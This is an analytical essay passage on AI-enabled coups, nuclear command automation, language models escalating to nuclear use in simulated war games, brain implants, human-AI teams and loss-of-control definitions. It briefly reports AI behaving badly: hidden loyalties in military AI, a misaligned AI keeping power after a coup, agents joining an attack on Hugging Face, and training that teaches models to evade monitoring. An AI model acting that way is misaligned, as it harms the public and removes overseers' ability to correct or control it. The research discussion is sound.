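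Coup plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. Davidson et al. point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. In Chile, the plotters had to find a willing officer to replace each loyal one, but with an AI force, plotters might only have to change its instructions.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to train their models to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties and protect them from tampering by senior staff. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the best systems. They say governments should require military AI to obey the law, whoever gives the orders. Governments should also buy it from more than one developer, so that a single hidden loyalty can't spread through the whole force.

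The rule about obeying the law is hard to apply because plotters often claim that the law is on their side. In Moscow they had the vice-president take over Gorbachev's powers, which the constitution allowed if the president couldn't do his job. Chile's plotters cited a resolution in which the lower house of Congress accused Allende of breaking the constitution. To disobey the Moscow plotters on legal grounds, an AI would have had to work out that Gorbachev wasn't really ill, while the plotters controlled much of the news. Human soldiers had the same problem, and an AI would have some advantages over them, since nobody could threaten its family and it needn't join the likely winner out of fear. A well-trained AI force might refuse more dependably than the Soviet army did, but this depends on who trains it and who can retrain it.

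An AI willing to help with a coup might also be too dangerous for the plotters to use. If they had got rid of the humans who could restrain it, a misaligned system could win power for them and then keep it for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead anyway and lose control of the country to the AI.

The best reason not to expect such a coup soon is that no army can yet fight without people. Even Ukraine's drones need soldiers to launch and repair them, and usually to fly them. But the soldiers who remain may not understand enough to refuse. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues write in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that the "human in the loop" is increasingly someone who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

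### Orders given in advance

Nuclear weapons raised this problem long before AI did. A president wants them to work whenever he orders an attack, even if an enemy has just destroyed the capital, and never to work otherwise. If only he can give the order, an enemy may be able to prevent their use by killing him, but sharing the authority with his commanders allows more people to start a nuclear war.

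In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if they came under attack and couldn't reach him in time. In January 1961, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a commander facing a substantial Soviet attack could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if communications failed. The commander would have been acting on a decision that a president had made years earlier without knowing anything about the crisis.

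The Soviet Union's answer was Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand". Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, and from the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). In their accounts, it works like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
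3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If there have been explosions and the General Staff is silent, a few duty officers in a deep bunker receive authority to act. They can launch command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter with no officers in the bunker, but Hoffman reports that they rejected it. The system went into service in 1985, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still operational. The public doesn't know how much of it is automatic today.

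Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received a warning of attack could wait to see if it was real, because retaliation would follow even if he died. The argument is good if the leader trusts the system and the sensors are right. The officers in the bunker would get almost all their information about the war from the system.

Soldiers might still refuse. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, but his report was more accurate than the system's.

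### Accidents in careful organisations

Some researchers believe that organisations can run very dangerous technology almost without accidents. Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and credited their safety to backup systems, constant training, learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first. The sociologist Charles Perrow disagreed, arguing that in systems that are both complicated and fast, small faults will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw.

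Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses, several during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in a case that had seemed to favor the optimists because no nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident.

On 25 October that year, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the alarm for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots believed war had started, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. The warning centre learned that the report was false when no explosion followed. Someone had been running a test tape of such an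 attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

Backup systems caused some of the danger. In January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been monitoring the early-warning radar there so that, if contact with the radar was lost, commanders could tell a fault from an attack. If the bomber had hit the radar instead of the sea ice, the crash could have looked like the start of a war. Sagan also found that the military learned less from its mistakes than the optimists' theory requires, because people hid the mistakes or blamed individuals for them.

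All these mishaps ended harmlessly, as backups are meant to ensure, and Sagan never claimed that accidental war was likely in any given year. But the last backup at Volk Field was a man in a car who had a minute or two to act. If an air force responded to alarms in seconds, someone in his position would not have time to intervene.

### Language models in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that language models could still shape the options those humans see. Several researchers have therefore tested models in imaginary crises. Three of these studies tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 2026, and it behaved very differently in each.

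| Study | What the model had to do | Size of the study | What GPT-5.2 did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payne | lead a nuclear power against another model for up to 40 turns | 21 games, 3 models | reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one |
| Jensen and colleagues | answer one multiple-choice question per crisis | 380,560 answers on four nuclear topics, 8 models | chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers about escalation |
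| Touchent | make the last move in a game where launching always wins | 30 runs per condition, 9 models | launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) matched GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other and against copies of themselves in war games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action that a rule simulating accidents escalated to full strategic nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

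These results are alarming, but the game rewarded escalation. Whichever side escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. A model that kept escalating may have done so only because that was how to win.

Jensen and colleagues based their escalation questions on 76 crises and asked each question five times. Models chose to threaten nuclear force in 8% to 22% of their answers, depending on the model. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% they included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. A general who asked only once would not see how easily the advice could have been different. The models also chose nuclear options about three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States. This isn't necessarily bias, since it may partly reflect real differences in policy.

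*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave models the choice to launch a nuclear strike at no military risk, since the enemy had no nuclear weapons and launching guaranteed victory. When the model's side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Instructing it to reason only in English raised the English rate to 93%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so a launch in this study is very different from a launch in a war.

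The instability can also work in people's favour. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day war game in which a small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries. A fifty-word prompt asking it to consider ways to de-escalate before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57%. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, reduced the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but ten runs per condition with one small model are too little evidence for that. A different short prompt might also make a model more aggressive.

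None of these games can show how often a model would recommend nuclear war in a real crisis, or whether officers would take its advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and their questions left out obvious steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information. The models may also have treated the scenarios as games rather than real crises. The studies do establish that a model's restraint in one test is a poor predictor of how it will behave under a deadline, in another language or with different rules.

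### The political cost of war

An army with no soldiers to lose would change politics even if it obeyed its government perfectly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons will make wars more frequent, even if each war kills fewer civilians, because leaders will face less political opposition when fewer of their own soldiers die. Shulman's superorganism, which could lose most of its members and restore them from files, is the extreme case.

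Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president must normally end military hostilities after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the United States bombed Libya for longer than that without approval. The Obama administration argued that the operation didn't count as "hostilities", partly because it involved no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. If a government could use that argument for a whole invasion by machines, legislators would lose much of their say over war.

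Machines may also be quicker to replace than soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the manufacturer of the Valkyrie, an uncrewed combat aircraft, claimed it could build several hundred a year for $2 million to $5 million each. A crewed F-35 fighter costs roughly $80 million, enough to buy 16 to 40 Valkyries. They couldn't do everything an F-35 can, but they don't need pilots, who take years to train. Military strength would depend less on how many young people a country has and more on its factories, chips and software. A rich country with a small population could become much more dangerous to its neighbours.

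Maas, Matteucci and Cooke doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons could soon cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions. Compared with existing weapons of mass destruction, such weapons are still too expensive and slow to produce in the necessary numbers. They think AI in or around nuclear command systems is considerably more dangerous.

There's a reasonable case that automation will prevent wars instead. Cheap weapons help defenders too, as Ukraine has shown by using drones against a much larger army. An invader that expects to face thousands of machines may decide not to attack. Losing a machine also puts less pressure on a government to retaliate than losing a pilot. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute. He said the strike would have killed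 about 150 people, and that it would have made a big difference if someone had been in the aircraft.

That reasoning works for small clashes, but it also makes them easier to start. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more of them between major powers and see a risk that some will grow into larger wars. They also expect weaker countries that can't kill an invader's soldiers to turn to terrorism and assassination. Their main remedy is to keep a significant number of human soldiers on the battlefield, which means a government would risk its own people's lives to make itself more reluctant to fight. Few governments are likely to do that while their rivals automate.

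The most extreme form of the deterrence argument concerns nuclear weapons. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may find a nuclear threat more credible if it is automated, because humans have less control over whether it is carried out. An enemy might be more afraid of a machine because it can't back down out of fear, but in 1983 an automated system would have had nobody like Petrov to doubt the warning of five missiles.

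## Whether human parts make a machine stronger

In 1983 the Soviet warning system worked better with Stanislav Petrov in it than it would have alone. People who combine humans with machines hope for this, but a human part can also slow a machine down, or overrule it when it is right. How dangerous a cyborg could be depends on which of these is normal. If a trader with a brain implant contributes something that no software can supply, she could outperform both ordinary traders and ordinary software. Otherwise the software would make more money without her, and her employer would keep her mainly because a court can hold her responsible.

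### Joining brains together

The fear that augmented people could gain a lasting lead is usually based on a feedback loop. Pearce, in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects people to use narrow AI (software that is good at one kind of task) to improve their own genes. He thinks enhanced people and their software would then keep improving each other. A genetic change made before birth takes about twenty years to produce an engineer, but implants might work faster. A company whose engineers could think slightly better with implants could design the next implant before its rivals.

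The lead would last only if rivals couldn't catch up by buying the same implants. Rivals might struggle to catch up if the implants took years to learn to use. That would be true of the most radical version of the idea, in which implants join several people's brains into one mind, as *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) proposes.

Sotala and Valpola start from split-brain surgery. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Experiments suggest that the patient then has two minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. They reason that connecting two people's brains would join two minds into one, and guess that it would take at least millions of connections. But a direct link would probably leave the pair with a single focus of attention and one shared train of thought,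 so Sotala and Valpola prefer to put a device between the brains.

1. Surgeons connect each person's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, to an exocortex, a prosthesis that processes information in the same way as the cortex.
2. At first the signals mean nothing to either side. Over months or years, brain and exocortex learn what each other's signals predict.
3. The exocortex begins to take part in attention. Areas of the cortex constantly choose between rival interpretations of their input, and each area's choice influences the others, so most of them end up representing the same thing. With enough connections, the exocortex could tip the balance, and the brain could tip it back.
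4. Memories spread to the exocortex, much as they already move from the hippocampus to the cortex.
5. Two people whose exocortices follow the same standard link them, and each can then draw on what the other knows.

This works only if the whole cortex uses variations of one basic algorithm, since engineers would otherwise have to copy hundreds of them. Sotala and Valpola have some evidence that it does. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes to the hearing area of young animals' brains, that area developed visual representations. Adults can also learn to see, to a limited extent, through a device that presses patterns onto the tongue. These experiments show that the cortex can adapt to a new sense, but not that it would accept another piece of cortex. Sotala and Valpola also admit skipping many practical difficulties.

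If joining minds did work, an economist joined to a physicist could notice a connection between their fields that neither would have thought to ask about. A joined group would also have no problem with members who leave the work to others. It would be more dangerous than an ordinary organisation, because an accountant who had merged with colleagues committing fraud would not report them. Sotala and Valpola ask whether people who refused to join would lose their jobs to those who agreed, and whether armies would start an arms race over the advantages in espionage and on the battlefield.

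Merging minds might end some conflicts between them but bring others into the group. In one example, two minds merge to promote communism, then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could also plant a deliberately flawed mind in the group.

### Why Bostrom expected little from implants

Bostrom's first objection to brain implants in *Superintelligence* is that the surgery can cause infections and bleeding, and the electrodes can move afterwards. He also cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. Someone with a severe disability may accept these risks, but a healthy engineer would want a very large benefit in return.

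He doubts that she would get one, because her eyes and fingers already connect her to computers. The retina can send nearly 10 million bits a second to the brain, which has a large visual cortex to interpret them. Extra input wouldn't make her think faster unless the rest of her brain could keep up. Making it keep up would require replacing almost the entire brain, and engineers who could do that would already have a human-level AI, which they could run on an ordinary computer instead of implanting it.

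Anders Sandberg, who has written about human enhancement for many years, points out in IEEE Spectrum's *The Ethics of Using Brain Implants to Upgrade Yourself* that he can upgrade his phone at a shop but would have to go to hospital to upgrade an implant. If the technology improved quickly, the first people to get implants would soon have the oldest hardware, so any lead they gained might not last.

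Bostrom also thinks that nobody could simply copy knowledge between brains, because each brain stores it in its own way. Sotala and Valpola reply that the brain and exocortex would learn to communicate with each other. That is reasonable, but it might take years, and the economist could get a physics degree in that time. The effort would be worthwhile only if a standard interface then let him connect to other people quickly, as Sotala and Valpola hope.

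His argument is weaker for output than for input. People read much faster than they type, so an implant that carried commands out of the brain might help even if one that carried data in did not.

### Implants in 2026

The best-known implant carries commands out of the brain by reading signals from the part that controls movement. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, implanted it in a first volunteer in January 2024. The company had 21 participants two years later and more than 30 by November 2026, all of them people with paralysis.

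Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's own figures. An able-bodied person sends about 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse. Several participants have reached that range with the implant, and one has passed 10. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute, roughly the speed of an average typist, by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. One man has fed himself with a robotic arm. Some of the implant's threads retracted from the first patient's brain, but Neuralink says that after it made changes, 18 of the next 20 participants had a better signal. It also says the device has caused no serious side effects.

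All this is a huge improvement for someone who couldn't use a mouse, but anyone who can use one would be having brain surgery to do what they can already do by hand.

Neuralink's implant is still experimental. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that American regulators have let the company start a late-stage trial that could lead to an application to sell the device. Musk has promised "high-volume" production. In The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients*, the head of a competitor takes this to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising towards the low thousands.

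Better hardware may not raise the speed much for healthy people. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in a 2025 paper that human behaviour, from typing to playing computer games, expresses only about 10 bits a second. If they are right, people are limited by how fast they think rather than how fast their hands move. Sotala and Valpola's exocortex might avoid this limit by sharing images and memories without first turning them into words or decisions, but that would need far more connections than any present implant has.

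In 2006 researchers reported that a paralysed man had controlled a robotic hand through 96 electrodes. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand, so the number grew tenfold in 18 years. Reaching a million would require three more tenfold increases, which at the same pace would take until the late 2070s. This is a poor forecast because it rests on two data points and companies now spend much more on the problem. It may also be possible to avoid wires. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), Neuralink has patented a method of placing lab-grown neurons on the brain's surface, where they would grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons and light would send signals back, but a patent doesn't show that the method works in people.

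### Chess teams

A person and a computer can work together without surgery, so their results as a team show how much a human part adds to a machine. Chess used to be the standard example.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov with both allowed to consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won. They were good at judging which program to trust in each position. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player who used a machine badly.

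Then the programs improved. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without studying any human games, then played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, and lost none. A player who overrules a program that strong will usually choose a worse move. Freestyle tournaments had become rare by 2017.

In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and think for days, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Chess without serious mistakes is probably a draw, so humans could still be improving the play while almost never changing the result. But human help seems to have clearly won games for only ten or twenty years after Deep Blue's victory.

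### What 106 experiments found

Chess is an unusually well-defined problem, so people might add more to a machine's performance on other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI and the two together did the same task. On average, people with AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

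Both can be true because a person may do better with a machine's help even when the machine would do better alone. Two of the tasks, designed the same way by the same researchers, show when this happens.

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

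The same pattern appeared across the experiments. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to ignore the advice. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its advice, made no significant difference.

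The result applies mainly to that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. On tasks such as writing or making images, the combination did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that people or AI couldn't do alone, where a partnership might matter most.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so nearly all of them tested AI that is now very old. Later studies used stronger models. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors descriptions of patients to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a second study, on how to treat patients, doctors with GPT-4 did better than those without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

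The loss was much larger when members of the public used the models. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. The language models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full description. People who consulted the same models did so in about a third of cases, no better than people without them. Many left out important details or didn't act on a good suggestion. These models are old by now too, but a better model would still have depended on what people told it.

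### If the human part adds little

As AI improves, more of the tasks that now resemble classifying birds will come to resemble spotting fake reviews. An organisation that wants the best performance will then have a reason to remove the person, and competition may force it to. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, similarly thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, perhaps by replacing the brain piece by piece. Even Trent McConaghy, who campaigns for implants, predicts in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces* that market forces will push people from a mixture of brain and silicon to silicon alone. Being a cyborg would then be a temporary stage before becoming an upload or an AI.

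An organisation could still keep people in charge so that someone is answerable for its decisions. In the hotel review experiment, letting people decide raised the error rate from 27% to 31%. A hospital or a court might accept that increase, but a trading firm probably wouldn't.

An organization might accept the drawbacks of keeping people in it and still get no accountability. *Organizational Posthumanism* (Gladden, 2016) describes Robert Gephart's 1996 picture of future management, in which a company's computer network makes the real decisions according to its own logic. The apparent manager is a cyborg so tied into the company's systems that she no longer has a will of her own. A loan officer who approves whatever the screen recommends is already close to this without an implant, though the bank can still name her as the person who made the decision if a customer sues.

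### If it adds a lot

If a brain joined to a machine remained much more capable than either alone, people with implants would have an advantage over everyone else. *Cyborg Mind*, a book on the ethics of neural interfaces, quotes a warning that the technology would give people with malevolent aims more knowledge and control, and so more ability to do harm. The cyborgs would still have human motives, so the danger would come from what some people could do to others.

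However, the people with the implants might not hold the power. In Horgan's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg*, the philosopher Susan Schneider says that the companies developing this technology see the brain and body as an arena for future profit. A trader with an implant would depend on a company for repairs and software, and might have to pay a monthly subscription. Around 2020 Second Sight, which made artificial retinas, ran short of money and stopped supporting them. More than 350 blind people around the world had its implants, and many could no longer get repairs.

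## Whether these systems form a class of risk of their own

In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, look for the main contributor to an accident, and in this case they would improve the software that recognises pedestrians. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, look instead at the pressures on Uber's engineers. They write that the car detected Herzberg early enough to brake, but that the engineers had switched off its emergency brake because an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

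Better software and less pressure would probably both have helped, but each way of classifying the accident draws attention to only one of them. Grouping companies, uploads and AI in one class similarly draws attention to remedies they might share, which is useful if similar remedies work on all of them and misleading otherwise.

### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies the term "loss of control" only to AI. The term covers cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly refers to people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down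 a model.

A runaway corporation staffed by people is therefore outside both definitions. If the Report's definition also covered organisations, the East India Company would have met it from the point of view of the people of Bengal, who had no way to regain control. It's less clear that the Company would have met it from Parliament's point of view, since Parliament eventually abolished the Company's rule by statute.

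An AI-run company may fall within the Report's definition, depending on how the AI came to be in charge. Uuk and colleagues explain that the previous year's edition distinguished active loss of control, in which AI evades or opposes human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because they trust the AI or have to keep up with competitors, until the decisions are too complex for anyone to oversee. The 2026 chapter on loss of control deals only with the active kind. It would cover a company whose AI hid its accounts from the owners, but not most of Critch's production web, where the boards give up their meetings voluntarily, even though everyone in that story dies.

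Groups of uploads are probably outside the definition as well. An upload is software that can do many kinds of work, but the Report is about systems that developers train, and it traces their bad goals to instructions or training. An upload's goals would come from the person whose brain was scanned.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Report's definition because it is narrow, which lets emergency planners concentrate on catastrophes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* takes a much broader view and defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person, a company, a state or a sufficiently goal-directed AI can have control in this sense. It requires four things:

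- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working loop of noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and doing it;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- parts whose goals fit together.

Anyone who lacks one of these has lost some control. Corporations, AI-run companies and upload groups can all lose control in this sense or cause others to lose it. People who use the definition also have to say whose control they mean. When Richard Wellesley fought wars that the East India Company's directors didn't want, the directors lost control of him and the people of Mysore lost control of their country.

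But this definition of losing control also covers a lorry driver who has a heart attack at the wheel and a smart heater that burns out. It is therefore too broad to show that corporations and AI belong to a special class of danger. It is more useful as a checklist for finding out what went wrong.

### Where the danger starts and how it unfolds

Turchin and Denkenberger sort AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose actions cause the disaster, because knowing whose actions are responsible shows where to aim prevention. They count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe. Their scheme includes ordinary corporations as a possible cause of an AI disaster, for instance when the owners of an AI company put profit before safety, but not as a danger in themselves. AI-run companies fit better, under the entry for an "ascending non-human economy", which Turchin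 and Denkenberger attribute to the interaction of many agents. They say that preventing this sort of process takes measures that affect all of society, since regulating any one agent would not be enough. Upload groups have no obvious place in the scheme. One entry covers simulations without feelings replacing humanity, but a superorganism of uploads that conquered the world would be a catastrophe even if its members had feelings.

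Zwetsloot and Dafoe object to sorting risks only into accidents and deliberate misuse. Their example is Europe's railways before the First World War. On one much-debated account, interlocking timetables forced armies to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which pushed even defensive governments towards war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this kind of cause structural and assume that, where it operates, changing one agent's behaviour often leaves the danger about the same.

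An industry whose members all have to behave badly to survive is a structural risk, but a single runaway corporation isn't if closing it ends the problem. The same distinction applies to AI-run companies and uploads. Competition that drives upload wages down to the price of a computer is structural, while one superorganism planning a war mostly isn't. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* likens part of the idea to Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes. It also warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Herzberg's death illustrates this difficulty, since it involved both a disabled brake and the pressure to disable it.

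*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) instead sorts risks by how they develop. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Both categories cover only risks from AI, so they exclude runaway corporations, and also uploads unless they count as AI. AI-run companies could cause either kind of catastrophe. However, the paper compares accumulation to greenhouse gas emissions and the build-up of nuclear weapons, which companies and states caused without AI, so the accumulative pattern also fits organisations well.

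It fits gradual disempowerment less well, because people might lose their influence but remain comfortable, with no collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome for this reason.

### Six systems compared

Another approach is to compare the systems themselves. The ratings in the table are rough, and those for uploads assume that uploading works.

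| | Speed | Ease of copying | Coherence | Dependence on people | Reach of the law | Moral standing of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation | slow | low | moderate | high | strong | full |
| State | slow, except with orders given in advance | low | low to moderate | high | weak | full |
| AI-run company | fast | high | moderate to high | moderate | moderate | uncertain |
| Cyborg | human | very low | high | high | strong | full |
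| Upload group | fast with enough hardware | high | very high at first | moderate | uncertain | full if uploads are conscious |
| AI alone | fast | high | uncertain | moderate | weak | uncertain |

These systems differ in speed. Corporations and states act slowly because they have to hold meetings and votes, although a state that has prepared its nuclear orders can act in minutes. A cyborg still thinks with a brain, which limits its speed. Software can be much faster, but an AI-run company that orders steel still has to wait for delivery. The first uploads might each need thousands of chips just to think as fast as the people they were copied from.

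An AI or an upload is a file, so each copy needs only hardware to run on. Anyone can copy a company's rule book or a country's constitution, but a second company or country would also need its own people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. The tests it shows used models from 2024 and early 2025, so later models may do better. An AI-run company would find these checks easier to pass because it would have a registered name and a bank account.

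These systems differ in how coherent they are. Employees disagree with each other, and the parties and ministries of a state disagree even more. Copies of one upload agree at first but later diverge. AI systems are harder to judge, since many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and many did not. An AI-run company could choose one model and give every copy the same instructions, which would probably make it more coherent than a mixture of AI systems with different owners. A cyborg is one person, but the maker of her implant may want to use it for purposes she doesn't share.

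**Dependence on people.** An AI-run company can do without most of a corporation's staff, but it still needs customers and people to do physical work. Uploads and AI systems need people to make chips and run power stations until robots can. A cyborg needs people to repair her implant, and she may come to depend on the implant too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant. After researchers took the assistant away without warning, these people solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. Someone who had relied on an implant for years might lose much more ability if it were removed.

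The law has more power over some of these systems than others. A court can seize a corporation's money and jail its directors, and police can arrest a cyborg, but no court has such power over a strong state. An AI-run company can lose its money but can't go to prison. An AI without a company owns nothing, so an injured person has to sue whoever built or used it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such harms can be hard to trace and that several companies may share responsibility. Police could arrest an upload who committed a crime, but a thousand copies of her with the same motives might still be free.

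**Moral standing.** Corporations and states are made up of people, who have rights whatever the organisation does. The organisation itself almost certainly feels nothing, but nobody knows whether any AI feels anything.

### The rights of a copied person

If an upload feels what her original felt, she seems to have just as much right not to be killed, tortured or owned. She may feel nothing, given Mandelbaum's doubts about consciousness, but if a society wrongly treated uploads as mere files, it might kill thousands of people.

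Giving every upload full rights would also be risky. In a town with 40,000 voters, a firm could win an election by running 40,001 copies of a loyal employee. The law could make each person share one vote with her copies, but after ten years those copies might disagree about everything. Or it could make each copy wait eighteen years to vote, which would delay the firm but not stop it. None of these rules is obviously fair to both the copies and the town.

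### Remedies that work on one case and fail on another

Closing a company is drastic, but it doesn't kill the people who work there. In June 2002 an American jury convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice, and within months the firm had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. By then, many of the roughly 85,000 people it had employed worldwide had moved to its rivals.

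If a court mistakenly deleted a group of 85,000 uploads, it might have killed 85,000 people. It could instead save and pause them, which nobody can do with humans, and restart them if they won an appeal. But a pause with no end date isn't much better than death. The members of a superorganism might not consent to deletion or a pause, because they agreed to be deleted to further the group's aims, not to help a court thwart those aims.

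Dissolution is too weak a remedy for an AI-run company. A court can take the company's money and remove it from the register, but a copy of the software elsewhere could start again under a new name. Dissolving a state usually requires military force, as when the Allies formally abolished Prussia in 1947 after winning the Second World War.

Closing one company also achieves little if competition is the cause, and changing the rules for everyone can work better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A manufacturer that gave up those chemicals on its own would have lost sales to its competitors, but the treaty applied to them too. Such agreements are difficult because countries have to agree on what the problem is and what to prohibit, then detect and punish violations.

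Competition rules also assume that the offender has competitors and wants to stay in business. A singleton has no competitors, and an AI with hidden copies and no interest in profit might ignore a fine. Some rules that protect human workers would hurt uploads. If the minimum wage for uploads were $20 an hour and their computers cost $5 an hour, uploads with jobs could save $15 an hour, but unemployed uploads would stop running unless the government paid for their computers.

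If an AI has learned the wrong goal, training it differently addresses the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin which was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Developers can retrain such an agent with the coin in different places. A company's owners can change the bonuses and replace the managers, but they can't put the same staff through thousands of practice years. Training has limits even for AI. The Report says that penalising a model for evading oversight can teach it to evade the monitoring instead. Training also doesn't remove the pressure on companies to compete, even if each company's AI does what its owners want.

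A firm could try to make an upload safe by editing her motives. If she has the rights of a person, this would be brainwashing, and a government that allowed such editing for safety would find it hard to stop firms from using it to make her work without pay.

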